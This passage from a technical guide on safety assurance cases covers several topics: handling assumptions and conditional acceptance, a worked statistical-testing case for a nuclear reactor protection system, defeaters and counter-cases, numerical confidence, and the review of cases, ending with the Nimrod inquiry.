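Needed for:      "Nobody has altered the wiring since 3 March"
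Accepted by:     Maintenance manager, 10 March
Reason:          The seals are numbered and kept in a locked
                 drawer; nobody has checked for older stock
Shown false by:  A seal outside the drawer, or a gap in the
                 numbers
Check:           Electricians count the seals every Monday
If it fails:     Stop the press, inspect the wiring again and
                 reopen the claim above
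```

The person who accepts an assumption should have some control over whether it stays true. The maintenance manager, who can lock a drawer, is therefore a better choice than the case's writer, who probably can't. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby also have assessors or subject experts record the probability that each assumption is true. Some of these estimates rest on judgement alone. Others, such as the chance of more than a certain number of sensor faults, may draw on operating history or a reliability analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assumptions of this second kind should perhaps become sub-arguments, which is sensible because a reader can check the history only if the case includes it.

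An assumption about a component can also become a requirement for whoever builds it. In one of Bishop and Bloomfield's examples, the claim that a system responds in time assumes that its subsystems can keep to their time budgets. They turn these budgets into requirements for the hardware interfaces and the software. Once a subsystem's own case shows that it meets its budget, the main case can cite that result instead of assuming it.

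The remaining assumptions need monitoring for as long as the system runs. Bishop and Bloomfield include "gathering field evidence to support assumptions" in the long-term work on a safety case. How often to check depends on how quickly a failure could cause harm. A weekly count of seals could leave altered wiring unnoticed for six days. For a vehicle that relies on good visibility, even a few seconds might be too long. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore describe software monitors that detect conditions, such as bad weather, in which a component is known to perform poorly.

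When an assumption fails, the team has to find every step that uses it, since one assumption can support several parts of a case. They may be able to replace the assumption with evidence, such as a new inspection. Otherwise they have to change the design or narrow the top claim. Until then, nobody should rely on the top claim to justify running the system.

### Accepting a system before its assumptions are verified

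Some evidence does not exist until the system is in use. A manufacturer can test a relay in a laboratory, but only years at the plant will show how often it fails there. Bishop and Bloomfield say that safety cases quite often include assumptions about components, such as their reliability or their tendency to fail safely, that are plausible but unverified when the system is accepted. They say the system may then be accepted conditionally, so that it goes into service while its operators monitor specified "areas of concern".

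Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, suggest a similar approach to safety integrity levels. Assessors could give a system a provisional level that reflects their initial uncertainty, and raise it after a period of successful operation. *Confidence* adds that the risk analysis has to include the greater risk during that first period. Anyone near the plant bears this risk while the operators collect evidence, and a conditional acceptance without a deadline can easily become permanent. The conditions should therefore include a deadline and specify what happens if the evidence does not arrive by then.

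Reducing the claim is sometimes a better option. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an example from Sizewell B. The software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the system on that basis, so they did not have to assume the original figure and wait for proof. After the reactor was licensed, extensive statistical testing supported the reduced claim with high confidence.

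### When a case is complete

Bloomfield and Rushby's completion rule requires every leaf to be evidence, an assumption, a residual risk or a reference to a completed sub-case. The main case also depends on any assumptions made in its sub-cases. If the case for a relay assumes a temperature below 40°C, so does the case for any press that uses the relay.

The placeholder side claim "something missing here" marks a gap in an unfinished step and must be removed before the case is complete. The writer deletes it if they find that nothing was missing, or replaces it with the missing claim. In a decomposition, the missing claim can be added as another sub-claim.

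Steps that allow only one sub-claim need a different repair. Bloomfield and Rushby let the writer add the missing claim either below the existing step or above it. Suppose an inspection record supports the claim that press 7 matches its drawing, and a reviewer points out that the inspection was months ago. The writer can weaken the existing claim to "press 7 matched its drawing on 3 March" and add a step above it that combines this claim with "nobody has altered the wiring since". The rest of the original argument stays the same.

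The completion rule is easy to abuse, because labelling a claim as an assumption takes much less work than supporting it. A team short of time could mark "the hazard log is complete" as an assumption and call the case finished. Even a case containing only a top claim marked as an assumption would satisfy the rule. A team should not mark the placeholder as an assumption either, because no observation could show "something missing here" to be false until someone says what is missing. A reviewer can look for such abuse by reading the list of assumptions first and asking whether the case was supposed to establish any of them.

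### How assumption doubt limits confidence

Assumption doubt is uncertainty about whether the assumptions behind an argument are true. Its effect on confidence follows from a short calculation. Let c be the claim, a the assumption and ¬a its negation. The probability of the claim is

P(c) = P(c | a) × P(a) + P(c | ¬a) × P(¬a)

The last term is the chance that the claim is true even though the assumption is false. The argument gives no reason to expect this, so a cautious assessor counts it as zero. This leaves a lower bound:

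P(c) ≥ P(c | a) × P(a)

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) derives the same bound in terms of doubt. In one of its examples, statistical testing gives 99 per cent confidence in a claim if its assumptions are true. An assessor who is also 99 per cent sure of the assumptions can guarantee only about 98 per cent confidence in the claim, which doubles the doubt from 1 to 2 per cent. If both figures are 90 per cent, the guaranteed confidence is 81 per cent.

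More tests of the same kind cannot remove this doubt. With 90 per cent trust in the assumptions, even a perfect test result would only raise the guaranteed figure from 81 to 90 per cent. Small doubts also add up. If a case needs ten independent assumptions, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90 per cent.

A second argument based on different assumptions can help. Suppose each argument gives 90 per cent confidence when its assumptions are true, and each set of assumptions has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously count two sound arguments as no better than one. The result then depends on how often both sets of assumptions are false together:

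| Chance that both sets are false | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

In the first row, the two sets always fail together, so the second argument adds nothing. Bloomfield and Littlewood warn that some connection between the sets is likely. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they may also have misunderstood the requirements when they wrote the specification for a formal proof.

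Evidence for a claim can also change how far an assessor trusts the assumption. After seeing evidence e, the assessor should therefore calculate the bound as P(c | e and a) × P(a | e), which also updates the probability of the assumption. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) gives an example from a mathematical model in which, with one set of starting beliefs, more than 17,000 tests without a failure reduced confidence in a system from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent.

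This many successes could mean that the system is very reliable, or that the test oracle is defective and misses failures. In the model, the successes increased doubt about the oracle. Confidence in the system also fell, because a bad oracle and a bad system tended to go together in the starting beliefs. Littlewood was unsure whether this would happen in practice but thought it hard to rule out. He also conjectured that doubt about assumptions is a harder problem than weak evidence. In this example, the engineers would learn more by planting a few failures to see whether the oracle reports them than by running another thousand tests.

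## A worked case: a protection system tested for reliability

A nuclear protection system monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. Each event that requires a shutdown is called a demand. Because months may pass between demands, engineers simulate thousands of them on a test rig and use the results to estimate the probability of failure on demand. A CAE case can set out what must be true for this estimate to apply to the plant.

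HARMONICS, an EU-funded project on the reliability of nuclear software, published such a case in January 2015 as part of a public case study of a stepwise shutdown system. The researchers generalised the example from a real but confidential one, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Rushby reproduces one of the case's CAE diagrams, which breaks down the doubts about the test results. The diagram gives no figures, but Littlewood and Wright's *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997) provides suitable ones from the testing of a real reactor protection system.

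### The case from top to bottom

This small case combines the two sources. An asterisk marks an invented figure.

```
Claim 1. The protection system is adequately reliable.
  Argument 1 (concretion). "Adequately reliable" means that
    it fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands.
  Side claim 1. This rate is good enough for the plant, which
    allows separately for hardware failures.
      Evidence 1. The plant's safety analysis.
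  Claim 2. In the plant, the system fails on at most 1 in
    1,000 demands, at 99% confidence.
      Argument 2 (substitution). The system will perform in
        the plant as it does on the test rig.
      Side claim 2. The rig represents the plant (see
        Claim 5).
      Claim 3. On the rig, the system fails on at most 1 in
        1,000 demands, at 99% confidence.
          Argument 3 (calculation). This follows from 4,603
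            tests without a failure.
          Side claim 3. The formula fits the tests (see
            Claim 5).
          Claim 4. The system passed 4,603 tests in a row.
              Evidence 2. The test log.

Claim 5. The test results are a sound guide to the plant.
  Argument 4 (decomposition). Each claim below removes one
    source of doubt.
  Side claim 4. No other source of doubt matters, and the
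    doubts that remain are small when added together.
      Evidence 3. An independent review of the test plan.
  Claim 6. The test demands are realistic.
      Evidence 4. A comparison of the tests with the plant's
        risk assessment.
      Assumption 1. The plant will face the mix of demands
        that its risk assessment predicts.
  Claim 7. No test affects the result of another.
      Evidence 5. A log of full restarts before every test.
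  Claim 8. The oracle detects every failure.
      Evidence 6. A trial in which the oracle detected all
        44* planted failures.
  Claim 9. The rig runs the same software as the plant.
      Evidence 7. Matching checksums.
```

The target of 1 in 1,000, the confidence level and the number of tests come from Littlewood and Wright. The records listed as evidence are invented. To stay short, the list links evidence directly to claims, a shortcut Adelard allows, and uses "fails" to mean that the software causes the failure.

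Unlike the other claims, Claim 5 supports two steps. The substitution depends on realistic demands and the right software, and the calculation depends on independent tests and a sound oracle. The HARMONICS diagram likewise groups the doubts about testing under one claim, with branches for the model of how the plant uses the system, the match between the tested and real systems, the test environment, and how these assumptions affect each other.

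### Deriving the number of tests

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a demand. It then passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A very unreliable system could still pass a few tests by luck, so n must be large enough to make this unlikely. For 99 per cent confidence, a system that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands may have at most a 1 per cent chance of passing every test. Any worse system then has an even smaller chance. The condition is

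0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(0.999) ≤ ln(0.01)

Since ln(0.999) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = −4.60517 / −0.0010005 ≈ 4,602.9

The system must therefore pass 4,603 tests. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that the protection system at Sizewell B was tested with 5,000 simulated demands. With no failures, 5,000 demands give about 99.3 per cent confidence in the same target.

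The same formula gives the cost of other targets:

| Highest failure rate | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Claiming ten times better reliability takes ten times as many tests, but cutting the doubt from 1 to 0.1 per cent takes only 1.5 times as many. A team with time for a few thousand more tests can therefore raise its confidence in a claim of 1 in 1,000, but cannot strengthen the claim to 1 in 10,000.

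### What the 99 per cent means

The derivation shows how rarely a bad system would pass the tests. It does not give a 99 per cent probability that this particular system is good, because that also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests. Littlewood and Wright give a version in which the assessor starts with no information and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n passes, the probability that p is below 1 in 1,000 is

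1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹

This reaches 99 per cent at 4,602 tests, one fewer than before. An assessor who accepts that starting point can therefore treat the 99 per cent as a probability.

Most assessors know more than this, since they have seen how the developers built and checked the software. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an assessor who starts with, say, 95 per cent confidence that a system has few or no critical faults, and uses random tests to look for failures caused by any that remain. For example, if a faulty version would fail on 1 in 1,000 demands and a sound one never would, 4,603 passes would raise the assessor's confidence that the software is sound from 95 to about 99.95 per cent.

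The plant's safety analysis also has to do something with the remaining 1 per cent. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating the failure probability as if it were now known to be 1 in 1,000, because the doubt covers every worse value. In the most pessimistic case, as Bishop and colleagues calculate it, a system that misses the target fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as

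0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

or 11 in 1,000. This is too pessimistic for a system that has just passed 4,603 tests, since one that always failed would have failed the first. With Littlewood and Wright's starting point, the figure after those tests is only about 0.2 in 1,000. The gap between the two figures comes entirely from the assessor's beliefs, so Evidence 1 should state which figure the plant's analysis uses and why.

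### Four sources of doubt

**Realistic demands.** The number of tests for each kind of event should be proportional to how often it happens in the plant. A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took its test conditions for a control system at an Idaho reactor from the reactor's risk assessment. Evidence 4 follows the same approach. Engineers may also want tests aimed at suspected weak spots, which Kuball (2024) includes under "enhanced functional testing". These can find faults that random tests would miss, but they do not support a numerical failure rate, so the team should not count them among the 4,603.

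**The tests must be independent**, meaning that earlier tests must not influence the result of a later one. Bishop and Povyakalo consider this condition easy to meet for a protection system, because operators normally reset it after each shutdown and the software starts from the same state. But restarting before every test can make the tests less realistic. In the plant, the software may run for months before a demand, and a slow fault, such as a counter that eventually overflows, would never appear on a rig that restarts every few minutes. The HARMONICS diagram includes a closely related claim, that the frequency of test demands does not affect the result. The case above lacks this claim, and a reviewer should ask for it.

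**A sound oracle.** For a reactor protection system, the right answer is often simple, because every simulated event should cause a shutdown, but the oracle must also check that the shutdown came in time. The HARMONICS diagram requires that any failure of the oracle be evident when it happens. Engineers would spend an afternoon investigating a wrongly reported failure, but nothing in the test log would show them that a reported pass was wrong.

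The test results apply only to the version of the software on the rig. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* applies the same condition to claims based on years of service, requiring that the software not change at all during that time. The checksums in Evidence 7 should also cover the settings, such as the temperature that triggers a shutdown, because the same program can behave differently with different settings.

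### If the oracle misses one failure in ten

The 44 planted failures in Evidence 6 are too few to show that the oracle detects "every failure". By the formula used for the main tests, an oracle that misses one failure in ten would detect all 44 with probability 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1 per cent. The trial therefore gives 99 per cent confidence only that the oracle misses no more than one failure in ten.

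Suppose it does miss one in ten, at random. If the system fails with probability p, the test log shows a failure with probability only 0.9p. The 4,603 clean results then limit 0.9p to 1 in 1,000, which means

p ≤ 0.001 / 0.9 ≈ 0.00111

The tests now support a claim of only 1.11 failures in 1,000 demands. To restore the original claim, the team has to put the lower detection rate into the formula:

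n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 5,114.6

The system must therefore pass 5,115 tests, 512 more than before. If the oracle missed half of all failures, the number would only about double, to 9,209. If the team keeps 4,603 tests and the original target, its confidence falls from 99 to about 98.4 per cent.

These repairs work only if every failure has the same chance of escaping notice. An oracle that checks whether the reactor shut down, but not when, will miss every late shutdown, however many tests are run. The planted failures in Evidence 6 should therefore include every kind of failure the engineers can think of, and a reviewer should ask for the list as well as the total.

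### If the demands may be unrealistic

Suppose the assessor has a 5 per cent doubt about Claim 6, perhaps because the plant has recently changed how it runs. If the 99 per cent counts as a probability that holds when the demands are realistic, the cautious bound for assumption doubt gives

0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405

The assessor can therefore rely on only about 94 per cent confidence in Claim 2.

A team that wants 99 per cent confidence overall has to divide the permitted 1 per cent of doubt between the tests and their assumptions, for example by allowing 0.5 per cent for each. The tests would then need 5,296 passes to give 99.5 per cent confidence, and the doubts about Claims 6 to 9 could total no more than 0.5 per cent. Shared equally, that allows about one chance in 800 that any one of them is false. Running the extra 693 tests is easier than justifying that much certainty in the assumptions,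 and few people could honestly claim to be that sure about the future mix of demands. The HARMONICS diagram makes the requirement explicit with a side claim that the sum of the doubts is far below a set limit, k.

The 5 per cent measures how likely the mix is to be wrong, but not how much a wrong mix would weaken the claim. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate this effect for an example with 3,000 successful tests of five kinds of demand. If the test mix is right, the tests support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. Only six of the tests covered the rarest kind, which was expected to make up 0.2 per cent of demands. If it makes up 10.2 per cent instead, the same tests support a limit of only about 40 in 1,000.

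The result is so much worse because six passes cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a system that fails on 39 per cent of such demands, and 39 per cent of 10.2 per cent is about 4 per cent. Adding 300 tests of the rarest kind lowers the figure to 2.2 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests of every kind restores the original 1 in 1,000, even if any one kind becomes more common by 10 percentage points.

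This gives the writer a better option than estimating the doubt about Assumption 1. With enough extra tests of rare demands, the writer can replace it with the weaker assumption that the share of each kind of demand will stay within a stated margin. The plant's operators can then check their records against this margin every year.

### If the system fails one test

One failure makes Claim 4 false and so removes the support for Claim 3, and in turn for Claims 2 and 1, but it does not show that those three claims are false. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, ten times better than the target, has about a 37 per cent chance of failing at least once in 4,603 tests. A team planning such a test should therefore allow time for a second attempt, even if it trusts the software.

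The engineers first have to decide whether the failure counts, since the rig may have sent an impossible signal or the oracle may have misjudged a correct shutdown. The HARMONICS case study makes this a separate step, called "sentencing of results". The team should write the rules for these decisions before testing begins, because afterwards everyone involved will hope the rig was at fault.

If the failure is real, the team could still support the claim statistically by running more tests. Littlewood and Wright calculate that one failure in 6,636 tests supports the same claim, at the same confidence, as none in 4,603. They add that a regulator would reasonably refuse to license a safety-critical system with a known fault, whatever the statistics. The developers therefore have to fix the fault, and Bishop and Povyakalo describe the usual practice as testing the corrected software from scratch.

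Starting again sounds strict, since it gives no credit for the earlier passes. It also ignores the bad news, however. A system that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands has about a 1 per cent chance of passing each time, so with enough attempts it will eventually pass even if nobody ever fixes anything. Littlewood and Wright therefore make the length of the second test depend on when the first failure happened. These are their results for the version that needs 4,602 passes at the start:

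| First failure | Further passes required |
|---|---|
| 1st test | 6,634 |
| 1,000th test | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd test | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd test | 2,033 |

An early failure suggests poor software, so the second test has to be longer than the first. After a late failure, the rule counts the long run of earlier passes in the software's favor. This is hard to reconcile with Claim 9, because those passes came from a different version of the program. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rule does not account for the possibility that a fix introduces a new fault.

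A cautious team can use the longer of the two required tests, which is the full original test after a late failure and Littlewood and Wright's test after an early one. The revised case then needs a new test log, new checksums and a claim that the fix removed the fault, supported by a rerun of the demand that exposed it. It should also keep the record of the first failure, because a reviewer who sees only the second log cannot tell whether the second test was long enough.

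## Reviewing a case and finding its faults

The people who write an assurance case want it to succeed, which makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in a way that supports what one already believes. A team that expects a protection system to be reliable may take 4,603 tests without a failure as proof of it, while an outsider would first ask whether the oracle was working. Part of a reviewer's job is to supply this outside view. Bloomfield and Rushby add that reviewers need to understand why the system is supposed to be safe, follow the argument as a whole and examine a few areas in depth, but should not repeat the developers' work.

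### Five checks, in order

In a long case, reviewers can spend most of their time just finding the argument. Tim Kelly, who developed GSN at the University of York, warned that this "industrial archaeology" leads to superficial reviews, which deal with the presentation and leave the reasoning alone. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, summarise his remedy, a review in four stages. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that it follows the rules of the notation, checks that it is complete enough to judge, and only then criticises it. For a CAE case, five checks cover much the same ground:

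1. Is every claim a proposition? Read the claims without the rest of the case and ask what would make each one false. Even specialists get this wrong. Graydon quotes a published safety argument in which one claim reads "Formal proof that Quat4::quat(NED, Body) holds for Fc.cpp". This names a proof but asserts nothing about it.

2. Does each step follow? Suppose that everything beneath a claim is true, and look for a way the claim could still be false. In the three-node case for the factory press, the claim was that the press cannot start while its guard door is open, because an open door leaves the motor without power. But many mechanical presses have a heavy flywheel that stores energy between strokes. If this press has one, the flywheel could drive a stroke after the motor has lost power. The wiring drawing would be accurate and the claim false.

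3. Is each side claim supported? In the protection system case, Side claim 4 is that no other source of doubt matters, and the evidence for it is an independent review of the test plan. Find out whether those reviewers looked for further doubts or only confirmed the ones already listed.

4. Does the evidence discriminate? Open the record itself and ask how likely it would be if the claim were false, which is what confirmation measures express. Claim 4 of the protection system case is that the system passed 4,603 tests in a row. An unreliable system will eventually do that too, if the team ignores the failures along the way. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add "and no other failures" to a claim of this kind.

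5. What is missing? This is the hardest check, because nothing in the document points to the gap. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, return to the father who wants to know whether Tim is a safe driver. They point out that the case contains nothing about the condition of Tim's car. They also imagine a testimonial that praises his driving but mentions a minor accident missing from the official record. Anyone who read only a summary of the testimonial would overlook it.

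Bloomfield and Rushby want the review to end with a "sentencing statement" giving the assessor's judgement and the reasons for it. Under one of their suggested headings, the assessor identifies what evidence could disprove the case. An assessor who cannot name any such evidence has probably not understood the argument.

### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters

An objection is most useful when it is specific enough to investigate. A doubt such as "I don't trust the interlock" becomes a defeater when it is made specific, as in "the flywheel can drive a stroke after the motor loses power." The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and engineers working on assurance cases later added a third kind, undermining defeaters.

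| Kind | What it challenges | Example for the press |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | On 12 May an operator saw the press start with its door open |
| Undermining | Evidence | The wiring drawing in the file belongs to another press |
| Undercutting | An argument step | The flywheel can drive a stroke after the motor loses power |

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. With the other two kinds, the claim may still be true, but the case no longer shows it. If the file contains the wrong drawing, fetching the right one may be enough, but the factory should stop using the press if an operator has seen it start.

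Writers use these terms inconsistently, sometimes even across their own work. In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby call inadequate evidence "undercutting", but under the definitions in their 2024 report it would be "undermining". A reviewer is therefore safer naming both the item under challenge and the kind of defeater.

People also confuse defeaters with hazards. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, observe that some published defeaters are failure conditions, such as a loss of power. A loss of power is a problem for the system, whereas the corresponding defeater is a problem for the argument, namely that the hazard analysis leaves out losses of power.

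### Answering a defeater

Someone now has to find out whether the defeater is true. If the maker's drawings show that the motor drives the press directly, with no flywheel, the developers have refuted the defeater and the original step stands. If the press does have a flywheel that can drive a stroke with the door open, the defeater is sustained, and they have to change the press, the argument or both. They can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt, provided they judge its risk small enough.

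A single defeater can lead to more than one of these outcomes. In this invented record, the engineers fix the main problem and accept what is left:

```
DEFEATER D7 (undercutting)
The flywheel can drive a stroke after the motor loses power.

Challenges:      The step from "the motor has no power" to
                 "the press cannot start"
Reason:          The parts list includes a flywheel
Assumes:         The clutch can engage while the door is open
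Severity:        A stroke could crush a hand
Finding:         Sustained; a trial on 4 June produced a stroke
Response:        Fitters added a valve that releases the clutch
                 when the door opens; the case now cites its test
Residual doubt:  The clutch could stick; the safety manager
                 accepted this risk on 20 June
```

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason, underlying assumption and severity for each defeater, especially when the team dismisses one. Later reviewers can then check why the team dismissed it, and reopen the question if the assumption stops being true. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the record is useful because the next reviewer will probably have the same doubt.

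Their software for Assurance 2.0, Clarissa, also shows which claims a defeater affects. It marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. While a defeater is open, the claim it challenges and every claim above that one are unsupported. If the defeater turns out to be true, the claim stays unsupported rather than becoming false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. To conclude that the claim is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent: "if the sub-claims are true, the claim is true; one sub-claim is false; so the claim is false".

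### Indefeasibility and the counter-case

Reviewers could raise defeaters forever, so they need a standard for stopping. Under the indefeasibility criterion of Assurance 2.0, developers and assessors must deal with every doubt they identify and be confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. They can accept a residual doubt and still meet the criterion, but a doubt that nobody considered violates it, even if that doubt would have turned out to be harmless.

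Reviewers cannot inspect a list of doubts that nobody has thought of. They can only judge how good the search for doubts was, by asking who took part, what they examined and what they changed as a result. A team that has listed 40 defeaters and refuted all of them may have built an excellent system, or it may have chosen easy defeaters. *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and a reviewer should be suspicious of a search that led to no changes.

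Reviewers can search harder for faults by writing a counter-case, an argument for the negation of the top claim. The top claim for press 7 was that it starts a stroke with its door open no more than once in 100,000 door openings. The counter-case would argue that it does so more often. Whoever writes it has to ask how a stroke could start with the door open, which would quickly lead them to the flywheel, the fitters who bypass the door switch during maintenance, and a switch that sticks. The original team asked whether the wiring was right, and could have inspected every wire without thinking of any of these.

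Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team build the counter-case. They note that one strong defeater is enough to establish it, just as an attacker needs only one weakness in a computer system while the defender has to guard against all of them. But a completely independent team may produce objections that have nothing to do with the original argument. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose deriving the first draft of the counter-case from the original case, by treating each of its claims as a source of possible defeaters.

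The second team's failure is some evidence for the top claim, but its strength depends on how well the team searched. In Graydon's example, a householder who looks inside her garage and sees no car can safely conclude that it contains no car. She could not conclude this about a warehouse after one look through the door, and most safety-critical systems are more like the warehouse. Bloomfield and Rushby presented the counter-case in 2020 as an idea still to be evaluated, so support for it comes more from this reasoning than from any trial.

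### What software can check

Software can easily find a claim with nothing beneath it, or a circular chain of claims, in which the writer has used the conclusion as a premise. But it finds the circle only if the same claim appears twice in wording it can match. If a writer supports "the press is safe" with "the press presents no unacceptable danger", the reasoning is just as circular, but the software will treat the two as different claims.

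Graydon shows another way a valid proof can go wrong. His example has three premises: Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and anything that belongs to a kind of thing found next to rivers is itself next to a river. A logic program correctly derives that Desert Bank is next to a river, but Desert Bank is a financial institution. Each premise looks reasonable by itself, and to find the fault someone has to notice that "bank" changes meaning between them. Checking the premises one at a time would therefore not be enough, even for a human reviewer.

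Murugesan and colleagues try to bring some of the meaning within reach of a program. Their method has four steps:

1. For each claim, the writer records an object, a property and an environment. A language model can read the claim and fill in these fields to save time.
2. A plug-in for the case-editing software ASCE translates the whole case into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that can also draw conclusions from missing information.
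3. People who know the field write rules about what a good case must contain. One rule might forbid the properties "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" for the same object.
4. A reasoning program called s(CASP) tries to derive the top claim and tests the rules. If a derivation fails, it tries the negation and displays the reasons.

The demonstrations of s(CASP) use a case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones. The case needed to show that the software meets its intent, is correct and is innocuous, meaning that it has no unacceptable side effects. In one demonstration, s(CASP) reported that the case lacked the property "innocuous". In another, a rule required every assessment to be complete, and s(CASP) found nothing in the case showing that the security assessment was complete. It also lists unresolved defeaters.

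These checks would save a reviewer some tedious work, especially when the writers revise a large case. However, the program found the unfinished security assessment only because someone had written a rule about assessments. It would not have detected that an assessment was missing if neither the case nor the rules mentioned it. An error in the first step is also dangerous, because the program would be checking a claim that nobody made. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases, but they do not report how many faults the method found or missed. Bloomfield and Rushby are among the co-authors, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

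### Adding up the doubts

Software can also calculate how doubts about the lower claims affect the top one. In a deductive step, the claim can be false only if at least one item beneath it is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If doubt means the probability that a claim is false, and the claim c rests on sub-claims s₁ to sₙ and a side claim w, then

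doubt(c) ≤ doubt(s₁) + … + doubt(sₙ) + doubt(w)

This is the sum-of-doubts bound. It does not require the items to be independent.

The earlier claim that a test process is sound rested on three sub-claims, about the oracle, the procedure and the software version, and on a side claim that nothing else could go wrong. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of these four claims, the four doubts of 5 per cent add up to 20 per cent, so confidence in the main claim is at least 80 per cent. If the four claims were independent, the assessor could instead multiply the confidences and get 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, which is close to the first result because the doubts are small.

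One weak item has a large effect on the bound. If confidence in the side claim falls to 80 per cent, the bound drops to 65 per cent, and more evidence about the oracle could raise it by at most 5 points. The calculation is most useful for finding such weak points.

A calculated confidence figure is much less useful as a verdict on a whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument with four levels, in which every claim rests on three sub-claims and a side claim, so there are 256 items at the bottom. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident in each item, multiplying those confidences gives less than 8 per cent confidence in the top claim. The doubts add up to more than 100 per cent, so the sum-of-doubts bound guarantees nothing. A writer could raise the figure by leaving items out, which would make the case worse.

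Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the figures are for comparing versions of a case and finding its weak parts. They also argue that a longer argument can deserve more confidence, because several small steps may each be far easier to justify than one large one. That is reasonable, but the result reflects this benefit only if assessors give the small steps higher figures, and those figures are the assessors' own opinions.

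#### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA made the best-known attack on numerical confidence. They examined 12 published methods for calculating it, of which five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or similar ways of combining evidence, and two used something else. They changed some details in the worked examples published by each method's inventors and recalculated the results. All 12 methods could produce an implausible result.

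A simple average can hide a serious gap. Suppose a team has dealt perfectly with nine hazards and ignored a tenth. The average confidence over the ten is 90 per cent, even if the tenth hazard is the one most likely to kill somebody. The sum-of-doubts bound is zero here, which is pessimistic but at least shows the reader that something is wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the 12 methods failed because people used them both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure confidence in it. In Assurance 2.0, assessors decide first whether the argument is sound and calculate probabilities only if it is. This would exclude the case with the ignored hazard. Their explanation is plausible, but when they wrote it they had not yet tested their own method on Graydon and Holloway's examples. They also let users choose between formulas and override results by hand. An experienced assessor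 might use this freedom well, but a team under pressure could adjust the figures until they look acceptable.

### Do reviews find the faults?

In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues looked for fallacies in three real safety arguments. Graydon, who reports their counts, lists 45 instances of seven kinds:

| Fallacy | Instances |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons for a claim | 16 |
| Ambiguous language | 10 |
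| Omitting key evidence | 5 |
| Red herring (an irrelevant premise) | 5 |
| Generalising from too few examples | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 |
| Assuming that the whole has the properties of its parts | 2 |

None of the seven is strictly a formal fallacy, which a program could detect from the shape of the argument alone. People therefore have to find most such faults, and they do so unreliably. When two reviewers examined arguments separately, each missed some fallacies that the other flagged. Graydon adds that some disagreement is normal, because one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies.

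It helps to have at least two people review a case separately and compare the faults they find. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many faults both have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that the second found half of all the faults, which would make 30 in total. Together they found 25, leaving about 5. The number remaining is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss a subtle fault.

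These counts are evidence that writing an argument down does not guarantee good reasoning. But Greenwell and colleagues could count the fallacies only because somebody had written the arguments down. An engineer who approves a system on instinct may reason just as badly and leave no record for anyone to check. Three arguments are too few to establish how common such faults are, and the counts do not show whether any of the systems was unsafe.

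#### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the accident, and that the people responsible for the case had wasted that opportunity.

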